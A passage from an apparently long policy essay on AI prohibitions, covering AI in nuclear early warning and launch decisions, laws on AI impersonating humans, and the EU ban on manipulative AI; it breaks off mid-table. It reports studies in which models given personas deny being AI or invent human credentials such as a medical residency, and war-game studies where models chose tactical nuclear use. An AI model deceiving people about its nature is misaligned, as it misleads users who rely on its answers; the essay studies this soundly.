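Much of what outsiders know about Perimeter comes from former Soviet officers, some of whom the journalist David Hoffman interviewed for his book *The Dead Hand* (2009). On this account, the leadership would activate the system during a crisis. It would then check for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and for a loss of contact with the high command. If it found both, the authority to launch would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could fire command rockets, which would fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the missiles below. The designers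 had also considered a fully automatic version without the officers, but the leadership decided against it. Some descriptions make the system sound more automatic, and Russia keeps the present arrangements secret.

If Hoffman's account is right, Perimeter kept a human in the loop in the simple sense that no missile would fly unless the officers acted. But sensors and fixed rules determined when the officers received their authority and supplied most of their information. With no contact from Moscow and instruments indicating nuclear explosions, they would have had little reason to refuse. A ban on delegating "launch authority" to a machine would probably have permitted this arrangement, since the authority passed from one group of people to another. A ban on delegating "critical command-and-control decisions" might not have, because the machine determined when the authority passed.

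The rejected version would have left it entirely to the machine to judge whether the conditions for a launch had arisen. A leader would have had to switch the system on, so defenders of this version could have said that a human still decided. But the leader would have decided only that a launch could happen under certain conditions. In the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, activating a weapon apparently didn't count as human intervention in an attack, and the same reading makes sense here.

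A drafter could also address the fully automatic version with a capability limit, such as the London meeting's proposal to prohibit systems able to trigger a launch autonomously. A capability limit is better for this kind of danger because it would apply as soon as engineers completed the system, whereas a use ban might apply only when a leader switched it on, probably during a crisis. But some of Perimeter's defenders argue that it made the world safer, since leaders who felt sure of retaliation had less reason to launch on an unconfirmed warning. If they are right, a ban would remove that benefit along with the risk.

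### What approval adds to an alarm

Real attacks are so rare that even a very good warning system will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a system periodically checks whether an attack is under way. The chance of a real attack at any one check is 1 in 100,000. The system detects 99 percent of real attacks, and when there is no attack it wrongly raises the alarm once in 1,000 checks. (These figures are invented for illustration.)

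Over 100 million checks, there would be 1,000 real attacks, and the system would detect 990 of them. It would also raise 99,999 false alarms in the other 99,999,000 checks. Only 990 of the 100,989 alarms would therefore be real, or slightly less than 1 percent. In general, if *p* is the prior chance of an attack, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then:

chance that an alarm is real = (*p* × *d*) / (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

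Suppose a person must approve every launch but sees only the AI's assessment, "attack detected". With no other information, the person cannot tell real alarms from false ones. If the person always approves, the approval step changes nothing. If the person rejects half the alarms at random, there will be half as many mistaken launches, but the state will also ignore half the real attacks, and each approved alarm will still have only a 1 percent chance of being real.

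If a second sensor is just as accurate as the first and its errors are unrelated to the first's, the two will agree on about 980 real attacks and 100 false alarms, so an alarm from both is real about 91 percent of the time. But if the second opinion comes from another AI system using the same data, the two may make the same mistakes, and the figure could stay close to 1 percent. Having separate evidence matters much more than the number of people or systems that agree.

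People can also draw on knowledge that isn't in the sensor data. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system malfunctioned and reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles. In 1979, US warning computers displayed data from a training exercise as a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked with the radar and satellite stations, which had detected nothing. Lin uses this kind of "test tape" as an example of an error that AI cannot fix, because recognising it takes knowledge from outside the system.

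Such knowledge can also mislead. In a severe crisis, a leader might put the prior chance of attack at 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 100,000. The same alarm would then seem about 91 percent likely to be real. If the leader has overestimated the danger, the alarm will seem more convincing than it should, so human judgement can make a false alarm more dangerous as well as catch it.

The calculation also gives some support for using AI. If better software cut the false-alarm rate to 1 in 10,000, the share of alarms that were real would rise from 1 percent to 9 percent. A ban on AI in early warning would rule out any such improvement.

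### How often people follow a wrong machine

Even a person with separate evidence may defer to the machine, as Khlaaf warned in the case of targeting. Experiments provide some good evidence on this, although none of it comes from nuclear command.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's shape whether it belonged to their own side or an enemy. They then usually received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

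The chance that people changed their answer after AI advice was 19 percent among those least familiar with AI, 29 percent among the moderately familiar, and 22 percent among the most familiar. Some knowledge of AI seems to make people rely on it more, though they become somewhat more careful as they learn more. These figures include people who were right to change their answer, so they measure how much people relied on the AI, not how often it misled them.

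In a follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the first survey. They analysed the easier rounds, in which a careful look at the aircraft was enough to find the right answer. Civilians switched to a wrong AI answer in 9.0 percent of trials and cadets in 3.9 percent. When the researchers counted only the trials in which the AI was wrong and adjusted for differences between the groups, the estimates were about 18 percent for civilians and 8 percent for cadets.

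Both groups rejected correct AI advice far more often, in about 45 percent of trials. Kahn and colleagues point out that rejecting correct advice can also kill people. They say the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected a correct identification by the ship's combat system before shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In 2003, failures in the automated identification system of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn blame these accidents partly on the opposite problem, an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

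The West Point result is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that training was the cause. The cadets volunteered, knew more about AI than the civilians and took the test three years later. The experiment also couldn't measure what happens when a machine misses a threat and gives no warning.

In the experiments, every participant looked at the aircraft and made a judgement before receiving any advice. This is the most important difference from nuclear launch, where a president can't look at the missile and may have formed no view before seeing the AI's assessment. The experiments therefore probably underestimate how much a leader in that position would depend on the AI. Better AI might not help, because years of correct warnings may leave people poorly prepared for an error. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate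 systems than with systems whose accuracy varies.

### Frontier models in simulated crises

If AI also writes the options or recommends one, its tendencies matter. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. In each of the 21 games, both sides chose simultaneously each turn from a ladder of actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

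The 95 percent figure that Marcus quoted from a press report appears to come from this study. In Payne's main results, it is the share of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, a category that begins with alerts and posturing. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the simulation included random accidents that made a player's choice more extreme. No model made a concession, even when losing badly.

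GPT-5.2 seemed to behave very differently under time pressure. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. This is worrying because a leader with missiles on the way would have very little time to decide, and a model that seemed cautious in tests without a deadline might not be cautious then. But 21 games is a small sample, and Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other details of those scenarios may explain some of the difference.

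Jensen and colleagues found much more restraint with a different method. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by international relations experts, varied details such as which country the model was advising, and asked each question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of answers, but chose to threaten their use in 8 to 22 percent.

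The answers were also inconsistent. All five attempts agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and on 24 percent a model chose a nuclear option in some attempts and a non-nuclear one in others. The models chose a threat or use of nuclear weapons in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States, which may partly reflect real differences in doctrine. Gemini was the most consistent model on the escalation questions, but it also chose nuclear use most often.

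The studies are difficult to compare because one was a long contest that somebody had to win and the other was a set of single multiple-choice questions. Jensen and colleagues didn't let the models ask for more information, which is often what a sensible adviser would do first. They also had no human answers for comparison, so we don't know whether experts would have agreed with each other more often than the models did. Neither study tested whether a model's recommendation changed a human leader's decision, though a ban on AI decision support would have to assume that it does. The results are a good reason not to leave the decision to AI, but a weaker reason to stop AI from giving advice.

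### A narrow ban or a wider one

A narrow ban would cover the last two steps, so no state could let AI decide on a launch or start the process of ordering one. Its main advantages are that it is easy to understand and that rivals have already accepted something close to it. States could also still use AI where it might reduce the danger, such as in filtering out false alarms. Lin thinks that many uses of AI in nuclear forces are harmless or would strengthen human control, and that only a narrow set could be catastrophic.

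Critics can answer that such a ban forbids what hardly any leader wants to do, while the influence of AI would grow in the steps before the decision. Kimball warns that an algorithm may give commanders under pressure menus of options that leave out creative solutions. A president who picks from such a menu has formally made the decision, but the algorithm has determined the available options.

Supporters of the narrow ban can reasonably reply that a promise is easiest to make before anyone wants to break it. Su and colleagues warn that nuclear-armed states may change their position as they seek the advantage of responding at machine speed. If one of them later considered an automatic response, an existing treaty would make that step more embarrassing and give its rivals grounds to object.

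A wider ban would cover decision support as well, perhaps by forbidding the use of AI to assess warnings or recommend responses. The calculation above is the best argument for it, since human approval adds very little when all the information comes from one AI system. The ban would also keep unstable recommendations away from a leader who has only minutes to decide.

The usual objection is that nobody could define the limits of such a ban. Lin describes uses ranging from spell-checking emails at Strategic Command to giving ChatGPT the launch codes, with most falling in between. Russian and Western experts also disagree about what counts as AI, and early-warning systems have contained automated parts for decades. Lin considers verifiable agreements on AI in nuclear command unlikely, partly because outsiders couldn't inspect the software. The General Assembly's vote also suggests that the nuclear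 powers would resist.

But a wider ban doesn't have to cover everything that uses AI, and Lin's method shows how a drafter could limit it. Lin divides nuclear command into five functions and applies six tests to each, including whether the stakes are low, whether a person has time to review the output, whether anyone can check it against the facts, and whether operators can separate the AI from the rest of the system. Day-to-day management of the forces passes every test, and advance planning passes most of them. Monitoring for an attack falls in the middle, while decision-making and the transmission of orders fail most of the tests.

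Lin offers this assessment only as a first attempt, and its answer that a person has adequate time to review AI output during monitoring looks too generous. During the fighting of May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles, one of which hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. Su and colleagues report that an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead, which is too little time for anyone to review much AI output.

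A third option is to set a condition on the launch decision and allow AI in the earlier steps. A state could promise that no leader will order a launch on AI assessments alone, and that officers with direct access to data from at least two kinds of sensor will first give their own view. This would still be a use ban, because it forbids a way of making the decision. It addresses the problem in the calculation, doesn't require a definition of every kind of decision support, and allows AI to reduce false alarms. Its weakness is that the officers might look at the AI's answer before giving theirs. A state could reduce that risk by having them record their view first, as the participants in the aircraft experiments did.

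A limit on the system suits the last step better than a rule about conduct. Kimball proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that lead to nuclear escalation. Launch equipment that software alone cannot trigger would complement the ban on delegation, because a leader who wanted to break the ban would have to rebuild the equipment as well as change a policy. Such equipment wouldn't stop people from launching because they believed a false warning.

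None of these wordings would give a leader more time. Lin suggests gaining time indirectly by banning anti-satellite weapons, weapons that strike the ground from space, and submarine missiles that fly on low, fast paths, which all shorten the warning of an attack. Kimball wants nuclear powers to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. A president with an hour to decide would need a machine's recommendation less and have a better chance of finding out whether it was wrong, though neither step would be an AI prohibition.

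## Impersonation of humans: a ban on deceivers or a duty on designers

A ban on impersonation would have to cover banks, dating sites, scammers and the companies that build chatbots, whereas a ban on AI nuclear launch would bind nine governments. A legislature can forbid people to use AI to deceive others about whom they are dealing with, or it can require developers to build systems that don't pass for human. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* lists impersonation under both kinds of rule, and legislatures have similarly divided between the two.

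Impersonation also covers two kinds of deception. A support chatbot called Maria passes as human without copying a particular person. A scammer who clones a daughter's voice to ask her father for money copies a real one. The chatbot deceives only the customer, and a clear notice would fix that. Cloning the voice also wrongs the daughter, who may object to the copy even when everybody knows it is fake. She needs a right to refuse, which a disclosure rule doesn't give her.

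### Counterfeit people

The philosopher Daniel Dennett made the best-known case for a ban in a 2023 essay for The Atlantic. He called AI systems that pass for human "counterfeit people" and "the most dangerous artifacts in human history", and said they threatened economies and human freedom. He wanted severe penalties for making them or passing them on, as with forged money. He also wanted a watermark like the pattern that stops photocopiers from copying banknotes.

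The historian Yuval Noah Harari, who later signed the *Global Call*, argued in The Economist the same year that the first AI regulation should "make it mandatory for AI to disclose that it is an AI". He wrote that if he could not tell whether he was talking to a human or a machine, "that's the end of democracy". He worried that citizens cannot debate if many of the voices are machines, which nobody can persuade but which can keep trying to persuade people indefinitely.

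Convincing chatbots could harm more than the people they fool, because they could make people suspicious of real strangers, as forged banknotes make shopkeepers suspicious of real ones. But unlike forged banknotes, human-like chatbots have many honest uses, including fiction, language practice and company. They may be more like play money, which is harmless as long as it is plainly marked. That favours Harari's disclosure rule over Dennett's ban on making such systems.

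Neither writer measured the loss of trust, but *RealityTest* (2026), a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, offers some evidence on how common it is to be unsure whether one is dealing with a human or an AI. In a representative UK survey of 503 people, 62.6 percent had been unsure at some point. About 90 percent of the experiences they described involved customer service, and very few involved fraud.

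### Machines that already pass

A capability limit on passing for human would come too late for text conversation. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports experiments, with first results released in 2025, that used the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950. An interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and an AI system at once, and after five minutes had to say which was the person. Interrogators who were only guessing would mistake the machine for the person half the time.

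The participants were 126 psychology students and 158 online workers, who produced 1,023 usable games. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human over the actual human in 73 percent of its games when it was instructed to act like an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B won 56 percent with the same persona, about as often as the people it competed against. ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot included as a check, won 23 percent.

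Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 new participants and a 15-minute limit. GPT-5 won 59 percent of its games and Llama 56 percent. People who knew about language models or often used chatbots weren't reliably better at spotting them. But the participants had no money at stake, and the researchers didn't recruit experts or test hours-long conversations, which matter more for romance scams.

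The result also shows that a capability threshold would be hard to apply. When told to convince the interrogator that they were human but given no persona, GPT-4.5 won only 36 percent of the time and Llama 38 percent. A regulator who tested GPT-4.5 with those plainer instructions would have concluded that it could not pass. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports Bergen's view that the models can appear human but are worse at working out what that would take. A user can tell them in a paragraph. Since Meta has published Llama's weights, nobody can withdraw the model.

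Live speech was harder to fake, at least until recently. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) played recorded conversations to 397 people and collected 2,968 judgements. Listeners judged the nine voice systems to be human 7 to 31 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for real people speaking English and 70 percent for those speaking Chinese. The systems followed the conversation well, but their flat rhythm, weak emotion and lack of hesitation made them recognisable as machines.

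Those recordings date from 2025, and AI video has improved quickly since. In October 2026, the video company Tavus announced a model that 48 percent of people on live video calls took for a real person, according to Tavus' *Griffin*. Yang (2026), in *新AI模型Griffin-Lite在视频对话中的表现几可乱真*, reports that this was 26 of 54 people after a one-minute call, and that the company's previous system had fooled only 2.4 percent. The test was small, and Tavus ran it on its own product. The company has nonetheless limited the model to a few trusted testers because people might mistake it for a human, and it is building a disclosure feature that users cannot turn off. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, by Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026), compared 37 AI agents with 636 people across six tasks, including conversation and describing images, so the trend extends beyond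 chat.

Copying a particular person is a separate skill, and the evidence on it is thinner. In *Who are you?* (2026), an AI system competed against an author it was imitating, and interrogators picked out the real author in 13 of 20 rounds. Twenty rounds are too few to tell whether the AI's 35 percent success rate differs from chance. Human impersonators in the same study did about as well. Voices are easier to copy than conversation. *RealityTest* cites earlier research in which listeners recognised AI-generated speech only 60 percent of the time. A scammer may need only one frightened sentence in a daughter's voice, in which case a limit based on long, fluent conversation would miss the danger.

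### What the laws require

California's bot law, in effect since July 2019, is a use ban that depends on intent. It forbids using a bot to communicate online with someone in California with the intent to mislead them about the bot's artificial identity. The ban applies only if the user also means to deceive them about the content of the communication in order to encourage a purchase or sale or to influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. The law defines a "bot" as an automated account whose actions are all, or substantially all, not the result of a person.

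*Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) describes this law as requiring AI systems to identify themselves, but the law's wording is much narrower. It doesn't cover a bot that flirts with lonely people for no commercial or political purpose, or the companion chatbot that claims, unprompted, to be a woman in Lyon. It also places no duty on the developer.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, first requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. Providers are those who develop a system, or have it developed, and market it under their own name. The duty does not depend on proof of intent. It does not apply where the fact would be obvious in the circumstances to someone who is, in TrustArc's wording, "reasonably well-informed, observant, and circumspect", or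 to some systems that the law authorises for fighting crime.

Deployers have separate duties from providers, according to CADE's *European Commission publishes guidance on AI Act transparency requirements* (2026). They must tell people about deepfakes, which the Act defines as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely seem authentic. For evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work, a deployer need only disclose the deepfake in a way that doesn't spoil the work. Deployers must also label AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A token review would not be enough under the draft guidelines, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* (2026).

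Article 50 comes closer to a behaviour limit than California's law does, but it is not quite one because it covers AI systems and not the underlying models, as Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* points out. A company that builds a helpline product on somebody else's model therefore carries the duty, and it might meet it with a notice above the chat window. If a shop using the product hid that notice, the model could still claim to be human. The shop would probably have to answer for this under consumer law, since the chatbot duty applies only to the provider.

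The Digital Omnibus, the amendment that came into force in July, left most of Article 50 on schedule. It gave some providers until 2 December 2026 to start putting machine-readable marks on generated content, and that deadline has now passed. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) explain the duties. They are not binding, but national authorities are likely to follow them, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A breach of Article 50 can cost a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

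Newer laws on companion chatbots, which offer friendship or romance, put duties on the company running the service. California's SB 243 requires the company to give a clear notice if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the companion was human. For users it knows to be minors, the company must by default repeat the reminder at least every three hours. New York requires a notice for all users at the start of a conversation and every three hours, whether or not they are likely to be misled. Both laws exclude ordinary customer-service bots.

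Since January 2023, China has required conspicuous labels on several kinds of synthetic content that might confuse the public, including imitation voices and conversation that simulates a human. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published stricter draft rules for human-like AI services. Providers would have to tell users plainly that they are not talking to a person, repeat the message in a pop-up at first use or when a user seems to be growing dependent, and suggest a break after two hours. The draft would also forbid services that simulate an elderly user's relatives.

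| Rule | Whom it binds | What triggers it | Main exceptions | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California bot law | The person using the bot | Intent to mislead, for a sale or a vote | Clear disclosure | July 2019 |
| EU Article 50, chatbots | Provider of the system | Direct interaction with people | Obvious cases; some crime-fighting systems | August 2026 |
| EU Article 50, deepfakes | Deployer | Realistic fake image, audio or video | Lighter duty for art, satire and fiction; some crime-fighting uses | August 2026 |
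| California SB 243 | Operator of a companion chatbot | A reasonable person would be misled; stricter for known minors | Customer service, some games and voice assistants | January 2026 |
| New York companion law | Operator of an AI companion | Start of a conversation, then every three hours | Customer service and some work tools | November 2025 |
| China's synthetic-content rules | Service provider | Content that may confuse the public | Lighter labelling where confusion is unlikely | January 2023 |
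| China's draft on human-like services | Service provider | Interaction with a simulated personality; first use, dependence or long use | Services without emotional interaction | Draft, December 2025 |

Most of the newer rules do not depend on intent to deceive, but nearly all of them regulate the notice that accompanies the conversation. They do less to protect a person who missed the notice, or never received one, and asks the chatbot directly whether it is human.

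### Asking a chatbot whether it is human

A behaviour limit on impersonation could require that a system never claim to be human, that it say it is an AI when asked, or that it say so without being asked. The OECD.AI post's wording mainly fits the first version, while the World Economic Forum article says that AI systems "must disclose their non-human identity", which could mean the third. A chatbot that answers "that's kinda deep for me" when asked whether it is human complies with the first version but violates the second.

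Gausen and colleagues argue that a model should answer truthfully when asked whether it is human. A deployer can leave out a notice, a phone call has no screen to show one on, and frequent announcements would spoil a role-playing game. Answering on request avoids these problems. They treat "Are you a human?" as a question about identity, which the model must answer truthfully, and "Are you my girlfriend?" as a question about a role, which it may answer in character. They also considered a fixed safe phrase, but fewer people would know it, and an attacker would know exactly what to train the model to ignore.

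Their tests show that current models fall far short of this standard. They asked six models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3, 20 versions of the question under 35 sets of instructions, ten times each, for 7,000 trials per model. As ordinary assistants, most of the models almost always said they were AI. When the instructions only described a 20-year-old woman called Jane, the rate fell below half for most of them. When the instructions also forbade any mention of AI, every model disclosed that it was AI in less than 1.5 percent of trials. Adding "Always disclose you are AI when asked" to those instructions raised the rate to less than 25 percent.

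*RealityTest* asked 784 participants in 49 countries what they would say to find out whether they were talking to an AI in situations such as a bank's support chat or a dating app. It then put the direct questions to 17 text models and six speech models that were playing a role but had no instructions about disclosure. Text models disclosed that they were AI in 8 to 92 percent of cases and speech models in 10 to 57 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5 disclosed most often, while GPT-4o did so in 13 percent of cases and the later GPT-5.1 in 86 percent. That difference suggests that developers can improve disclosure. But adding one sentence telling the best models never to say they were AI cut their disclosure to between 3 and 27 percent.

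*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 a human persona and asked each model five questions, 20 times each. Some were blunt, such as a demand that the model admit to being an AI. No model admitted it in any of the 300 attempts.

Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, asked 16 open-weight models how they had acquired their knowledge and what its limits were, which let them mention being an AI without requiring it. Across 19,200 responses in total, they did so in at least 99.8 percent of responses as plain assistants and in 36.2 percent as professionals. These figures are not comparable with the others because nobody asked the models directly whether they were AIs. Some models playing a neurosurgeon described a medical residency, which would mislead a patient taking their advice. Telling the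 neurosurgeon models to answer honestly if asked about their true nature raised disclosure from 22.7 to 66.6 percent, whereas a general instruction to be honest barely helped.

All these audits tested models older than the strongest current ones, but they point to the same weakness. The models could describe themselves accurately, but they usually followed their deployer's instructions to do otherwise. None of the models tested with hostile instructions would therefore comply with a behaviour limit. Gausen and colleagues suggest training models to treat persona and style as adjustable and disclosure as fixed, and adding filters that recognise the question and correct the answer. Developers already use similar methods against other harmful output, with imperfect results.

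### What an outside test can and cannot find

Anyone with an account can test this limit, which is a great advantage over the military proposals. A regulator doesn't need the model's weights or the developer's cooperation. It can ask the model whether it is an AI in thousands of ways, add hostile instructions, and publish the results. Graders can usually tell easily whether an answer discloses that the model is an AI. A regulator can also call a company's helpline as an ordinary customer to check the product that people actually use.

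The regulator would have to vary its test questions widely. In *RealityTest*, the wording of the question accounted for 26 percent of the variation in text models' disclosure, compared with 18 percent for the choice of model. A model trained to handle a published list of questions could still be unreliable on others, so the regulator should keep some questions secret.

An excellent test result would not cover open-weight models after their release, because a scammer can train the model to stop saying it is an AI. It also would not cover edited output. A short program could delete every sentence containing "I'm an AI" before the victim sees it, or a person could copy the model's replies into a dating app and write their own answer when the victim asks whether they are an AI.

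The larger gap is that many people don't ask directly. In *RealityTest*, only 31 percent of the questions were directly about identity, although the participants knew that their task was to find it out. Some instead asked whether their partner was married, or suggested a video call. Direct questions were less common in the dating scenarios, probably because they would insult a real match. If 31 percent of people ask directly and the model answers truthfully 92 percent of the time, about 28 percent get a truthful answer to a direct question. Indirect questions might add some, but people who suspect nothing would not ask at all. Answers on request therefore need to be combined with a notice at the start, which the deployer is usually in the best position to give.

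### Four cases

Suppose an online shop's AI agent, which has the name Maria and a smiling photograph, helps a customer return a pair of shoes. California's bot law probably doesn't apply, because a return is neither a sale nor a vote, and the shop may have chosen the name without meaning to deceive anyone. Article 50 applies to the provider unless it is obvious that Maria is a machine, which the human name and photograph make less likely. Under a behaviour limit, the agent could keep the name but would have to tell a customer who asks that it is an AI. A design duty does the most good in this case, because millions of people talk to such agents, hardly any shop needs to deceive them, and fixing one model would correct the behaviour in thousands of shops.

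Fiction that a user has asked for calls for more care. Someone might want to question a detective from 1920s Chicago who insists he is flesh and blood. A use ban would allow this, since the user knows it is a game and isn't deceived, but a limit against ever claiming to be human would ruin it. The rule that Gausen and colleagues propose is better, but the model still has to work out whether "Are you human?" is part of the scene or a sincere question. When in doubt, it should step out of character for a sentence, even though this slightly weakens the atmosphere. Role-play with AI companions can last for months, and *RealityTest* notes that people who knew at first that they were talking to an AI may become less sure. Occasional reminders make more sense there than in a detective story.

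Neither kind of rule should catch a person who asks AI to draft an email, reads it and sends it under their own name, because a human stands behind the words. Under California's definition the account is not a bot, and the recipient isn't interacting directly with an AI for the purposes of Article 50. A carelessly worded behaviour limit could still stop a model from drafting ordinary emails, since a sentence like "It was lovely to see you on Friday" implies a physical presence. The limit should apply to what the system claims about itself to the person it is talking to. If the user then lets an AI agent answer all the replies alone, the recipients are talking to a machine, and a disclosure duty should begin.

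The case of the cloned daughter's voice is different because the caller is already committing fraud. A duty to disclose adds an offence the police might charge him with, but it won't make him disclose. A rule that the system must truthfully say whether it is an AI helps only if the father asks, and Gausen and colleagues concede that victims of kidnapping scams seldom think to. The rule doesn't help if a human is speaking through software that changes his voice, because he can truthfully say he is human. That answer doesn't tell the father whether the caller is his daughter, which is what he needs to know.

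Rules on cloning tools are more promising. A developer could require proof that the speaker consents before the software copies a voice. China's 2023 rules go partway by requiring providers to prompt users to get separate consent from the person whose voice or face they edit. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 covers tools whose primary purpose is to produce someone's voice or likeness without permission, much as a purpose-based ban on nudification apps would. Open-weight cloning software would escape a consent check, but many scammers use whatever is cheapest and easiest. For this form of impersonation, a use ban with a consent requirement for toolmakers fits better than any rule requiring AI to disclose that it is a machine.

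### Compelled disclosure and free speech

In the United States, a law that forces people to say something can violate the First Amendment, and courts usually examine such laws closely. The Supreme Court also protected anonymous political leaflets in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). A bot can post a poem, a joke or a political argument that a human wrote, and a label may change how readers take it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, raised such concerns about early versions of California's bot law. The legal scholars Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo added in *Regulating Bot Speech* (2019) that enforcement could unmask humans, because the owner of an anonymous account accused of being a bot may have to reveal who they are to prove otherwise.

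The usual reply is that disclosure concerns what is speaking, not who. A campaigner could label an automated account and still keep their own name secret. Listeners also have an interest in knowing whether they are talking to an AI, and the Supreme Court has been more lenient towards rules that make businesses state plain, uncontroversial facts about their services (*Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, 1985). "You are talking to an AI" is such a fact. This reply is strong for Maria and for companion apps, which are commercial products, but weaker for political and artistic bots, and it doesn't address the point about unmasking.

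Whether a disclosure duty survives in court can depend on its details. In 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law on election deepfakes, partly because the label it required on parody could have filled the whole screen. California's bot law is narrow partly to survive this kind of challenge, but as a result it leaves a lot uncovered.

A duty to answer truthfully when asked would probably be easier to defend than a permanent label, because it applies only when a listener wants to know and leaves poems and jokes unlabeled. A developer might argue that a model's answers are the developer's own protected speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit against the companion company Character.AI, declined to hold at that early stage that a chatbot's output was speech. If higher courts decide that it is, the government would have to justify even this small duty, though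 preventing a company's product from falsely claiming to be human seems a good enough reason. The duty also carries much less risk of unmasking anonymous speakers, since a regulator can test the model itself and never needs to ask an account holder for identification.

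## Mass manipulation: measuring persuasion and proving harm

A regulator can find out whether a chatbot claims to be human by asking it. Finding out whether a chatbot manipulates people is harder, because a transcript shows what the user read but not whether they understood how the chatbot was influencing them, or what they would have decided without it. A ban on mass manipulation has to either depend on these effects in people's minds or somehow avoid them.

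Suppose a bank's chatbot is promoting a risky investment fund to a pensioner. It could compare the fund's costs and past returns with those of safer funds and leave him to decide. It could tell him, falsely, that the bank guarantees his money. Or it could keep returning to his fear of becoming a burden on his children until he agreed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) would count all three as persuasion in the broad sense, but only the first as rational persuasion. The other two are manipulation, because they bypass his ability to reason. Deception is the kind of manipulation that deliberately creates a false belief.

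Akbulut and colleagues also separate the process from the outcome. Playing on the pensioner's fears wrongs him even if he leaves his money where it is, while honest advice can cost him his savings if the market falls. A ban on manipulative techniques would cover the first case, and a ban on harmful effects might cover the second. The European Union's ban requires both a manipulative technique and a harm.

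### Article 5(1)(a), element by element

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published that month, set out four conditions. An authority must establish all four, plus a plausible causal link from the technique to the distorted behaviour and from that behaviour to the harm. The EU's Court of Justice, not the Commission, has final authority to interpret the Act.

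The article first requires that someone place a system on the market, put it into service or use it. Both the company that sells the pensioner's chatbot and the bank that runs it can therefore break the law, even before any customer has opened the app.

The system must then use one of three kinds of technique. A subliminal technique works below conscious awareness, such as an image flashed too quickly to notice. A purposefully manipulative technique exploits biases or weaknesses, for instance with background sounds that make users anxious. A deceptive technique presents false or misleading information, as in the Commission's example of a chatbot that uses a synthetic voice to pose as a relative.

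The European Commission reads "purposefully" broadly, so the ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation. A system may, for example, learn to manipulate from its training data or because people rewarded manipulative answers during training. This reading brings the article close to a behaviour limit. However, a provider can escape the ban if the manipulation was incidental and it had taken suitable precautions. A chatbot that sometimes makes things up is also not normally deceptive in this sense if the company has warned users and built in safeguards.

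Next, the technique must have the objective or the effect of "materially distorting" behaviour, which means appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision and leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The Commission borrows from consumer law, under which an authority has to show only that a practice is likely to affect an average consumer. The authority can therefore ask how the bank's average customer would probably respond, rather than what one pensioner was thinking. It can look at specific individuals when the messages are so personal that an average means little.

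Finally, the distorted behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The main types of harm are physical, psychological and financial, and an authority considers how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. The guidelines describe a wellbeing chatbot that encourages users to exercise without rest or water, which could give them a heart attack. By contrast, Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that a music service may detect a listener's mood and choose songs to match, provided it avoids playing them too much depressing material.

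The table applies these conditions to the pensioner's chatbot and to one that a party uses to win over voters.

| Condition | Savings chatbot | Election chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Act | The seller markets it and the bank uses it | The party uses it |
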